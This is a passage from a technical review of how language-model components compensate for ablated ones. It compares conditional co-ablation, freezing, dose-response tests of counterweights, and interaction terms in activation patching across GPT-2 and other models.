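and its score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit by the same amount has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Large changes to the logits of very improbable words add little to the size. The researcher ranks the candidates by score and looks for backups among the highest. The score subtracts the intact effect so that a component that was equally important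 before and after the removal does not count as a backup. The method requires neither the right answer nor gradients, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

Two propositions support the method. Proposition 1 concerns scores computed from a component's activation in the intact model, the sensitivity of the output to that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone. It states that such scores can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof constructs a network with two candidates, $b$ and $n$, whose activations $a_b$ and $a_n$ are both 1:

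$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\, q + (1-q)\,a_b \,\right] w.$$

Here $w$ is the contribution that produces the behaviour, and $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. When $q = 1$, the factor $1-q$ is zero, so neither ablating $b$ nor changing it slightly has any effect. The same is true of $n$, because it does not appear in the formula. When $q = 0$, $b$ supplies all of $w$, so ablating $b$ removes $w$ from the output, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

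The proposition explains how standard methods can miss a backup, but it does not show that real networks contain perfectly dormant ones. It also covers only the three kinds of information listed. Someone who could read the formula from the network's weights, or who noticed that $b$ takes input from the same words as the primary components, might suspect that $b$ is a backup without removing anything.

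Proposition 2 says exactly what the change in a candidate's effect contains. The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the two separate effects:

$$I_{us} = \delta z_{\{u,s\}} - \delta z_u - \delta z_s.$$

Consider a component and its backup, each able to supply an output of 2 if the other is missing. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 2, so the interaction is 2. If the primary set contains two components, $s$ and $t$, then

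$$\delta z_{u|\{s,t\}} - \delta z_u = I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust},$$

where $I_{ust}$ is whatever part of the effect of removing all three remains after subtracting the single effects and the interactions between pairs. For larger sets, the change likewise equals the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one removed component. This makes the method efficient: with three primary heads and 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, it needs 283 runs over the prompts beyond the initial intact run, whereas computing only the pairwise interactions would need 567.

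Proposition 2 is an algebraic identity that holds for any function of the components, so it is not evidence about how networks behave. The sum can also hide interactions that cancel each other, and it differs from the score, which compares the sizes of two effects and ignores their direction. If a candidate lowers the answer's logit by 1 before the removal and raises it by 1 afterwards, its effect has changed by 2, but its score is zero.

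An interaction between layers does not always mean that they back each other up. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat (the unit of loss) per token. Removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. If the layers backed each other up, removing them together would raise the loss by more than the separate removals combined. The paper concludes that the layers' effects are not independent, but that this alone does not identify a compensation mechanism.

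### Measuring repair by freezing

Growth in a candidate's ablation effect shows that the model depends on it more, but not that its response helped. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore uses a second measurement. After removing the primary set, the researcher freezes the candidate and checks whether the behaviour gets worse:

$$\mathrm{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u).$$

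Here $m$ measures the behaviour, for instance the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Freezing a candidate, unlike ablating it, preserves its contribution from before the removal and blocks only its response to the removal. A positive value means that the response had been offsetting part of the loss, which could not happen if the primary components' pathways had failed. A value of zero for one candidate doesn't rule out compensation, since another component may have compensated instead, or may do so when the first is frozen. For the same reason, the repair values of separate components need not add up to the total.

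The toy network $Y = 2Z + R(Z)$ shows how the two measurements differ. The primary component $Z$ falls from 1 to 0, and the candidate is the later part $R$, which an ablation sets to zero. For simplicity, the size of an effect is the squared change in $Y$.

| Later part | $R$ before → after removal | Co-ablation score | Repair by freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: 2 if $Z < 0.25$, otherwise 0 | 0 → 2 | +4 | 2 |
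| Counterweight: $2 - 2Z$ | 0 → 2 | +4 | 2 |
| Counterweight: $1 - 2Z$ | −1 → 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Counterweight: $-2Z$ | −2 → 0 | −4 | 2 |

All four offset the loss completely, and freezing detects this every time. The co-ablation score finds the backup, but it gives one counterweight the same score as the backup and ranks another below an irrelevant component. A component that merely stops erasing, like the late MLPs in Chinchilla, can therefore provide all the compensation and still rank last. Freezing is the better test of whether a component compensates, but it does not show whether the component was a backup or a counterweight.

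### Other mechanisms and other models

On the Mary and John task, conditional co-ablation ranks the known backup heads of GPT-2 small far better than scores taken from the intact model do. No other task has an established list of backups, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses repair by freezing as the standard in a wider test. The test covers four primary sets in GPT-2 small:

- heads that copy the name to the output;
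- S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name;
- induction heads;
- duplicate-token heads, which detect that a token has occurred before.

Each set appears with three prompt templates, giving twelve cases. The scores and the repair values come from different prompts, so agreement between them can't be due to chance features of a single sample.

The rank correlation between score and repair across candidate heads was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only +0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). The correlation was about 0.2 for the name-copying and induction sets, 0.07 for S-inhibition and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The count of 11 overstates the evidence, because the three templates for each set share the same model and removed heads. Growth therefore gives some information about repair, but a head's rank alone predicts little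 about how much it compensates.

Part of the disagreement may come from counterweights, which the score can miss. Most heads may also do so little repair that their order is mostly noise, which would lower the correlation even if the top of the ranking is right. The correlation measures order, not amount, so it does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads receive little compensation.

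A second test covers eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The primary set in each model was the four strongest induction heads, and the behaviour was predicting the second copy of a random token sequence. Each method then chose ten more heads to remove along with the primary set. The table gives the damage as a multiple of the damage from removing the primary set and ten random heads. The third column shows a stricter control, which removes the ten next-strongest induction heads instead. The last column shows AtP*, a method that estimates ablation effects using only gradients from the intact model.

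| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Next induction heads | AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 4.87 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 6.94 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.50 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.68 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 1.84 | 2.11 |
| Average over families | 6.70 | 3.75 | 6.86 |

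Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, and more than removing the next induction heads in five. Qwen accounts for much of the high average, which would be 3.55 without it. AtP* did slightly better on average, although it uses only the intact model. If conditional co-ablation's advantage came from finding dormant backups, AtP* should have done worse. The test also cannot distinguish backups from heads that were important all along, because removing either kind causes damage. The results show that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter in many models, but not whether those heads took over after the removal.

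### The objection that a removal compares only two states

Even the strongest of these results compare the intact model with the model after a complete removal. They are therefore open to Ahmad and colleagues' objection that removal cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to how much is lost.

The network in the proof of Proposition 1 illustrates the problem. The proof uses only $q = 1$ and $q = 0$, but the formula also gives an output for values in between. At $q = 0.5$, candidate $b$ supplies half of $w$, and at $q = 0.9$ it supplies a tenth. The "perfectly dormant backup" therefore contributes in proportion to the primary set's loss of strength, with zero contribution at full strength, and neither proposition requires a component to switch on.

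The objection casts doubt on the claim that the later components were idle before the removal, but not on the claim that networks compensate. The 70% restored in Chinchilla's middle layers and the loss of behaviour under freezing are the same whether the response is sudden or gradual. But the strength of an upstream signal varies between ordinary prompts, and a component that responds in proportion to it would do so even when nothing had been removed. An explanation of the intact model would then have to include that component, while it could omit a true backup, which responds only after a failure.

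The evidence from partial removals so far favours a gradual response. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled down the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small in steps of a quarter, the backup heads' output grew in nearly equal steps, and Ahmad and colleagues found roughly linear responses in most of the components they tested. A gradual response is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's hypothesis that a later head responds to how far a task is already done. The head they found in GPT-2 Medium behaves this way, since its contribution falls in proportion to how much of its own output they add to its input. It remains unknown whether the attention layers in Chinchilla also respond gradually, because McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output completely and did not test whether layer 20 would respond if only half of that output were lost.

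## The view that the opposition exists before the removal

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components had been opposing the removed one all along. If so, we would expect a gradual response, and the model would not need to detect a failure or keep any part in reserve.

### Copy suppression

The first detailed case was an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which researchers had noticed in earlier studies because it lowered the logit of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it does much the same thing across ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers lean towards repeating "love", and the head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

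To measure how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They compared the resulting shift in the model's predictions with the shift from removing the head's direct effect altogether. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of that effect. The head's weights are also consistent with this. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

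Such a head compensates in the same way as the erasing MLPs in Chinchilla. In the Mary and John task, the name-copying heads predict "Mary", and this head and a similar one in layer 11 lower "Mary" in response, though not by enough to change the answer. When a researcher removes the name-copying heads, the two suppressing heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that these two heads accounted for 39% of the total change in later heads' direct contributions after that removal. Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If the layer-10 head stops lowering a word, the word is still a strong prediction at layer 11, so the second head suppresses it more.

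Such an opponent is also easier to explain than a backup, because it improves predictions even when nothing has failed. McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative reasons why training might produce it. It may curb overconfidence, since removing the layer-10 head's direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident. It may correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. Or it may correct a side effect of using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which tends to make a model repeat the current word. The last reason can't fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form of it appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

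### Opposition in other models

Opposition of some kind seems to be common. Ahmad and colleagues cite a paper by Mark Oskin (2026) that compared the contributions lowering the predicted token's logit with those raising it in 18 models. The opposing contributions totalled a median of seven times the supporting ones. The model can still predict that token, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the other tokens' logits may have fallen even more. But the figure doesn't show that the opposition depends on any particular upstream component. A neuron that always subtracts 3 from the logit would count towards the opposing total, but it would still subtract 3 after another component was removed, so it wouldn't compensate for the removal.

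In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala and colleagues tested for such dependence between neighbouring layers. They found opposition in five of seven model families but not in GPT-2 or Phi, so this opposition cannot explain the compensation others have found in GPT-2. To see whether a layer responds to the one before it, they multiplied the earlier layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer received it. As the factor rose, the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs fell almost linearly.

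They also calculated how the next layer would respond to a tiny change in its input. Among the fifty directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, the responses clustered around two values. In one cluster the next layer cancelled the change completely, and in the other it increased the change by about half. Because this calculation leaves the model essentially intact, it is good evidence that opposition does not depend on a removal. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next deletes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They say they did not test this idea.

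One result fits simple opposition less well. When the factor was 0, so that the next layer received nothing from its predecessor, the cosine became positive, especially in the earlier layers. This means the next layer was writing in the direction of the missing output, whereas a layer that only erases should have written nothing in that direction. Patrawala and colleagues caution that so large a change puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that a separate repair mechanism might be responsible. The cosine also does not measure the length of the vectors, so a linear change in the cosine does not mean that the amount of opposition grew in proportion.

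### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues ran a graded test on much smaller parts of a model and measured amounts instead of angles. In their task, the model classifies a statement as true or false. They took true statements from a corpus of facts and made a false version of each by swapping one attribute for another of the same type. A pair might differ, for example, only in whether Honus Wagner played baseball or hockey. They kept the pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, between 478 and 598 for each model. The outcome $D$ is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict (for a true statement, "true", "True" and so on) minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong verdict.

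The next step is to choose what to disturb. In each model Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons that support the right verdict on true and false statements alike, which they call the core. If a core neuron has the activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\, \frac{a - a'}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. While the model reads the true statement, a dose of $+1$ leaves the activation at 3, and a dose of $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ lowers it to 2.5. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 2, where it no longer indicates which statement the model is reading. A dose of $-1$ gives it the partner's value, 1, and $-3$ pushes it past that to $-1$. A zero or mean ablation also lands somewhere on this scale, though at a dose that varies from prompt to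 prompt.

The last step measures what a later part of the model contributes while the core is at a given dose. Ahmad and colleagues call these parts directions, meaning fixed vectors that the model adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. A direction can be an MLP neuron's output or a piece of an attention head's. For a direction $r$,

$$E_r(\lambda) = D(x; \lambda) - D(x; \lambda,\ r \leftarrow r').$$

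The first term is the margin on prompt $x$ with the core dosed. The second is the margin in the same dosed model after $r$ is set to $r'$, its value on the partner prompt with the core at the same dose. The difference is positive when $r$ supports the right verdict and negative when $r$ works against it. Any harm the dose does by itself lowers both margins and cancels out. Everything after $r$ can respond to the new value, so the measure also captures the effects $r$ has through later layers, which reading its output through the unembedding would miss.

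### A straight line or a switch

Within the range between the two natural values, $-1 \le \lambda \le 1$, Ahmad and colleagues claim that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through $r$, and with what sign. If the slope is positive, $r$ passes the signal on and is called a relay. If it is negative, $r$ works against the signal and is called a counterweight. The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes at dose 0. Since the core then has the same value on both prompts, any remaining difference in $r$ must come from information that reaches $r$ by another route.

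For example, one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowers the logits of words such as "false". Its fitted intercept is $-1.79$ and its slope is $-1.16$, so the formula gives a contribution of $-2.95$ in the intact model, $-1.79$ at dose 0 and $-0.63$ at dose $-1$. The measured values were about $-2.9$ in the intact model and $-0.5$ at dose $-1$. The neuron works against the right verdict throughout, but less so as the core's signal weakens.

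Intermediate doses matter for the same reason as in the toy networks, where only setting $Z$ to 0.5 distinguished the counterweight from the backup. On a graph of contribution against dose, the counterweight's contribution would form a sloping line, while the backup's would stay flat and then jump.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to measurements at doses $+1$, 0 and $-1$, then measured at $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ to check whether the new measurements fell on the line. The table gives their results for four instruction-tuned models. The last column is $R^2$, which is 1 if the lines predict the new measurements perfectly and 0 if they do no better than each direction's average.

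| Model | Core neurons | Share of effect lost when the core is reversed | Later directions tested | Counterweights | Relays | $R^2$ on new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Sixty-eight of the 81 directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Of the remaining 13 directions, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

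Ahmad and colleagues describe the cores as carrying more than half of the effect, but their percentages come from giving the core its partner's value (a dose of $-1$), not from removing its signal (a dose of 0). If the core alone determined the verdict, swapping in the partner's value would turn Llama's combined margin of 7.78 into $-7.78$, a loss of 200%. A loss of 53% is about a quarter of that maximum. The average margin stayed positive in all four models even with the core reversed, so a large part of the information about truth must pass outside the core.

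The evidence against a sudden switch is fairly strong. If a direction behaved like the toy backup, a line fitted at the three original doses would miss its value at $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ by about 40% of its range. The actual lines missed the new measurements by a median of 9%. But these measurements are averages over hundreds of prompts, and an average could rise smoothly even if the direction switched on abruptly in every prompt, at a different dose in each. Ruling this out would require the curves for individual prompts.

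The results also do not show that the response is exactly straight. Ahmad and colleagues tried two other predictors on the same held-out doses. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced the misfit by a factor of about four, and a quadratic curve reduced it by about six. They conclude that the response is smooth and that a line captures most of it, but do not claim that the line fits better than every other smooth curve. Only doses outside the fitted range could distinguish the curves, and the response levels off there, with just ten of the 68 directions staying on their lines past a dose of $-1$.

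### Evidence from the weights, and its limits

If the slope reflects a lasting connection, that connection should be visible in the weights without running the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that a core neuron writes with the vectors through which each later direction reads the residual stream, using random readers in the same layer as a baseline. Better matches tended to go with steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match predicts only the order of the slopes, not their values or signs, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also wouldn't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, since a backup would have to read the component it replaces.

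Other checks make it less likely that the effect comes from one particular intervention. The main counterweights also responded in the base models, before instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues trained a different disturbance that acts on many layers at once, and compared 31 directions under the swap, the new disturbance and both together. Fifteen of the directions came to support the verdict on both true and false statements in all three conditions. Ahmad and colleagues also calculate that changes in normalisation account for at most 4.5% of the responses they audited.

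The main limit is the narrow range of tests. The four-model results come from one task and one token position, where the model outputs its verdict. The only other test used the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and the code was not yet public.

Ahmad and colleagues also restricted the test to directions that strongly raise or lower words for truth and falsity, such as "wrong", "lie" or "genuine". This excluded components that prepare information for later layers without writing such words themselves. They chose the directions from the weights alone, before giving any dose, so the responses could not have influenced the choice. The table covers only 16 of the 6,310 legible directions they count in Qwen. As they acknowledge, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays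 therefore describes this selection, not language models in general.

The size of the effect also varies greatly. With the core reversed, Ahmad and colleagues also set one counterweight in each of three models to its partner's value, to measure how much of the surviving margin on true statements depended on it. In Gemma the margin fell by 31%, from 1.55 to 1.08. In Llama it fell by only 1.7%. In Qwen it rose from 1.12 to 1.50, because the neuron described above was still opposing the verdict. A direction can therefore have a reliable slope without offsetting much of the loss.

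### Whether a gradual response can be a takeover

A smooth response is evidence against a component that stays idle until something fails, but not against one that takes over work in proportion to how much is missing. In McGrath and colleagues' toy example, $y = x + f(x, u)$, a gradual takeover would be $f = u - x$, while erasure is $f = -x$. Both are linear in $x$ with slope $-1$, and they differ only in the constant $u$, which the later component gets from the input without going through $x$.

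In the dose law, the intercept corresponds to that constant. A direction that only erases the core's signal has an intercept of zero. It opposes the right verdict at dose $+1$, contributes nothing at 0, and supports the right verdict at $-1$, where the signal it opposes favours the wrong one. Ahmad and colleagues emphasise that many counterweights cross from opposing the verdict to supporting it. At negative doses, this crossing is not evidence of a takeover, because a direction that only opposes the core's signal would also cross. A positive intercept is a clearer sign, because it means that the direction supports the right verdict when the core's signal is absent.

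Their fitted values include both patterns. The steepest counterweight in each model has a negative intercept, so it still opposes the verdict at dose 0, but less than before. These neurons fit the view that removal partly releases an existing opposition. In the Qwen neuron, about 39% of the opposition in the intact model depends on the core, and the rest would remain.

About a third of the 52 counterweights have positive intercepts. Most of these intercepts are tiny, but a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of $-0.093$. According to its fitted line, it contributes 0.002 to the verdict in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. A gradual backup would give the same values, and the neuron counts as a counterweight only because its slope is negative.

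McDougall and colleagues had already distinguished two mechanisms that can both produce a negative slope. When the name-copying heads predict "Mary", a suppressing head attends more to that name and lowers the name's logit. A backup head attends less to the name than it otherwise would, but raises the name's logit when it does attend to it. Removing the name-copying heads therefore makes the suppressing head suppress less and the backup head copy more. Both changes favour "Mary", so both heads would have negative slopes, but only the backup head takes over the copying that the removed heads did.

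The results therefore support the standing-opposition view's claim that many later components respond to the upstream signal before it is removed. They give less support to the claim that every such component merely stops opposing the signal after removal, because for some the linear law describes a gradual takeover.

The slope may not be a property of a single pair of components either. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues compared dosing both neurons with dosing each alone. In Mistral, reversing both core neurons together changed the later directions by more than the sum of the two separate changes. They attribute the excess to the untouched core neuron, which keeps carrying the signal when only one is dosed. In Gemma, the joint change was slightly smaller than the sum (0.43 against 0.47). If the changes are not additive, the response to one core neuron depends on the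 state of the other.

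## The view that effects belong to combinations of components

If the effect of one core neuron depends on the state of another, a score for either neuron alone is incomplete. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that this problem is probably widespread in patching experiments. In their preprint, posted in June 2026 and revised in November, they split a component's noising score into the component's own effect and an amount that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

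### Four runs of the model

Let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. Write $M(x)$ for the component's value on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ for the output on $x$ when a researcher sets the component to $m$. Without patching, the output is simply $Y(x)$. Measuring the component takes four runs: one on each prompt without patching, one on the clean prompt with the component's corrupted value (noising), and one on the corrupted prompt with its clean value (denoising). The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the output lost through noising, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the output gained through denoising:

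$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x').$$

Information can also get past the component without going through it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this route the bypass. For an attention head, it consists of the residual stream that enters the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the change in the output when the bypass goes from its corrupted to its clean values while the component stays corrupted:

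$$\mathrm{PDE} = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x').$$

The two routes, measured separately, need not account for the whole difference between the prompts. The interaction (INT) is whatever remains:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \big[Y(x) - Y(x')\big] - \mathrm{PIE} - \mathrm{PDE} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x').$$

Adding PIE to the right-hand side cancels $Y(x', M(x))$ and $Y(x')$, which leaves $Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$. Therefore

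$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

The effect measured by noising includes the interaction, which denoising leaves out. Pearl's aspirin patient is an extreme case. Neither the treatment nor the aspirin helps on its own, so the pure indirect effect (PIE) and pure direct effect (PDE) are both 0, and the interaction accounts for the entire recovery.

Authors use the names for indirect effects differently. If the corrupted prompt counts as the untreated condition, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE), and they use "NIE" for Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. A reader comparing two papers has to check which prompt the model was running on when the researcher changed the component.

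### Redundancy, dependence and a failed pathway

Suppose that a component $M$ and its bypass $B$ both carry the same signal, with the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output may need either of them (an OR gate), need both (an AND gate), or depend on $B$ alone because nothing reads $M$. The four runs then give these outputs:

| Network | Clean | $M$ noised | $M$ denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
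|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ OR $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $M$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $B$ only, $M$ unread | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising gives 0 for both the OR gate and the unread component, so it cannot distinguish redundancy from a failed pathway. Denoising can, because it puts the signal into $M$ in a network where $B$ lacks it, and the output then rises from 0 to 1 only if something reads $M$.

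The measurements that work for other kinds of compensation also fail to detect the OR gate's redundancy. When a researcher noises $M$, $B$ keeps its value, which is enough to keep the gate's output at 1. If $M$ writes only to the gate, its direct effect is 0, and the compensatory effect is 0 because no later component changes. Inspecting each later contribution separately or freezing wouldn't help, because there is no response to find or block.

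Heimersheim and Nanda described the same two gates in 2024. They suggest that OR gates in real transformers can come from parallel components such as backup heads, and AND gates from serial ones, where a later head depends on an earlier one. They illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the head's clean output has no effect while "Peace" is missing. The neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer because it was computed from clean values of everything before it. A large PIE therefore shows that a component's value is sufficient, but does not rule out a role for the earlier components that produced that value.

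If a backup supplies $M$'s signal only when $M$ is absent, the two together produce the same outputs as an OR gate. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where the strongest name-copying head has a PIE of 2.58 but an NIE of only 0.29.

### Where all three measures are zero

Denoising fails for a counterweight. In the toy counterweight, $M$ contributes $2M$ directly and a later part contributes $1 - 2M$. With the bypass signal $B$ added to give the network some behaviour to explain, the output is $B + 2M + (1 - 2M) = B + 1$, whatever the value of $M$. The four runs output 2, 2, 1 and 1, so NIE, PIE and INT are all 0, as they are for the unread component. Yet $M$ writes 2 to the output in the clean run. Only the direct effect, a loss of 2 when every other component is frozen, reveals the cancellation.

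Incomplete cancellation is harder to notice. If the later part offsets 70% of a contribution of 1, NIE and PIE are both 0.3 and INT is 0, so the component looks like a weak but independent contributor.

The same is true of a gradual takeover, in which a later part contributes $B - M$. The output is $M + (B - M) = B$, and all three measures are again 0. In the denoising run, the later part cancels the restored signal because the component is active while the bypass is not. If the later part could not go below zero, it would contribute nothing, and PIE would be 1, as in the OR gate. Denoising can therefore detect a backup only if the backup's response departs from a straight line somewhere in its range. The responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured were close to straight lines, so an INT near zero is weak evidence that nothing compensated.

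Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for a related problem. Patching a whole component does not show whether it acts through a later component or acts directly while the later one boosts or cancels its signal. Path patching, which patches one connection at a time, shows whether the direct route exists. This is the same remedy as measuring the direct effect, and it also fails for the OR gate, where cutting either connection alone changes nothing.

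### When the interaction is large

Proposition 3.2 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues gives the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted values, and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference for the bypass. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output. The four runs put the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. If $\Psi$ is smooth, then

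$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\, \|\delta_B\|\, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\| .$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is over the same region. These derivatives measure interaction, which is how the effect of a small step in one direction changes after a step in another. In the proof, NIE and PIE are integrals of the slope of $\Psi$ along opposite sides of the parallelogram, so their difference is an integral of the change in that slope from one side to the other.

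The product $MB$ behaves as an AND gate. Its second derivative with respect to $M$ and $B$ is 1, and both values change by 1 between the prompts, so the formula gives an INT of $+1$. The expression $M + B - MB$ behaves as an OR gate, with a second derivative of $-1$ and an INT of $-1$. If the corrupted prompt lowered $M$ only to 0.5, the INT values would be $+0.5$ and $-0.5$.

INT is exactly zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if their effects add over the parallelogram. The counterweight meets the second condition because everything in it is linear. The bound is only an upper limit, so two distant prompts can still produce a small interaction if the curvature is low or averages out.

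How much this matters in practice depends heavily on the task. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a verb form that matches the subject, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between NIE and PIE, so noising and denoising would give nearly the same ranking of components. On the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, so in the larger model the result of one experiment is a poor predictor of the other. Two models are too few to conclude that the disagreement grows with size. Interaction was also small in Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias, where the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

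Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested small transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a human-written program into network weights, so the mechanism is known in advance. INT was negligible in 99 of the 129 programs. In the other 30, about 23%, components interacted even though the computation had been designed in explicit steps. Interaction can therefore arise without the disorder that training leaves behind, though it isn't present in every network.

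### Removing several components together

INT compares one component with everything that bypasses it. To find out which other components it interacts with, a researcher has to patch several at once. Write $Y_{\mathcal{C}}$ for the output on the clean prompt with every component in the set $\mathcal{C}$ noised. For two components $A$ and $B$, the cross-interaction (xINT) is defined like the pairwise interaction in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, as the part of the joint loss that the two separate losses do not account for:

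$$Y_{\varnothing} - Y_{\{A,B\}} = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B).$$

Theorem 4.1 extends this to any number of components. The joint loss equals the sum of the single NIEs plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. Each NIE is itself PIE plus INT, so a joint patch contains interactions between each component and its own bypass as well as interactions among the patched components. The number of possible cross-interactions grows quickly, from four with three components to about 67 million with 26.

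Like Proposition 2 of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the theorem is an algebraic identity and is not evidence about how networks behave.

The signs of INT and the cross-interaction (xINT) are easy to confuse. INT is $-1$ for the OR gate and $+1$ for the AND gate, and xINT is the reverse. INT is positive when a component has a larger effect with the rest of the model in its clean state, whereas xINT is positive when a component has a larger effect once its partner is removed.

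#### Removing every head in GPT-2 small

Knockouts on the Mary and John task show how large cross-interactions can be. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later replaced heads' outputs with their values on prompts with three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference fell over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
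|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The losses from ablating the circuit and the other heads separately sum to 6.19, so the cross-interaction between them is about $-2.52$. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, which means that without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name.

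This is the reverse of compensation, since the remaining heads make the loss worse. It is consistent with the evidence for backup heads, because the known backups are among the 26 heads in the circuit and are removed with it. But heads outside the circuit cause part of the loss of 4.75 once the circuit is gone, so a researcher who attributes all of it to the circuit will overstate the circuit's contribution.

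The figure of 1.44 has a similar problem. Researchers often test a circuit's faithfulness by keeping its components clean and corrupting everything else. The loss in that test is the NIE of everything outside the circuit, so it too includes interactions.

#### Backup and dependence in the same circuit

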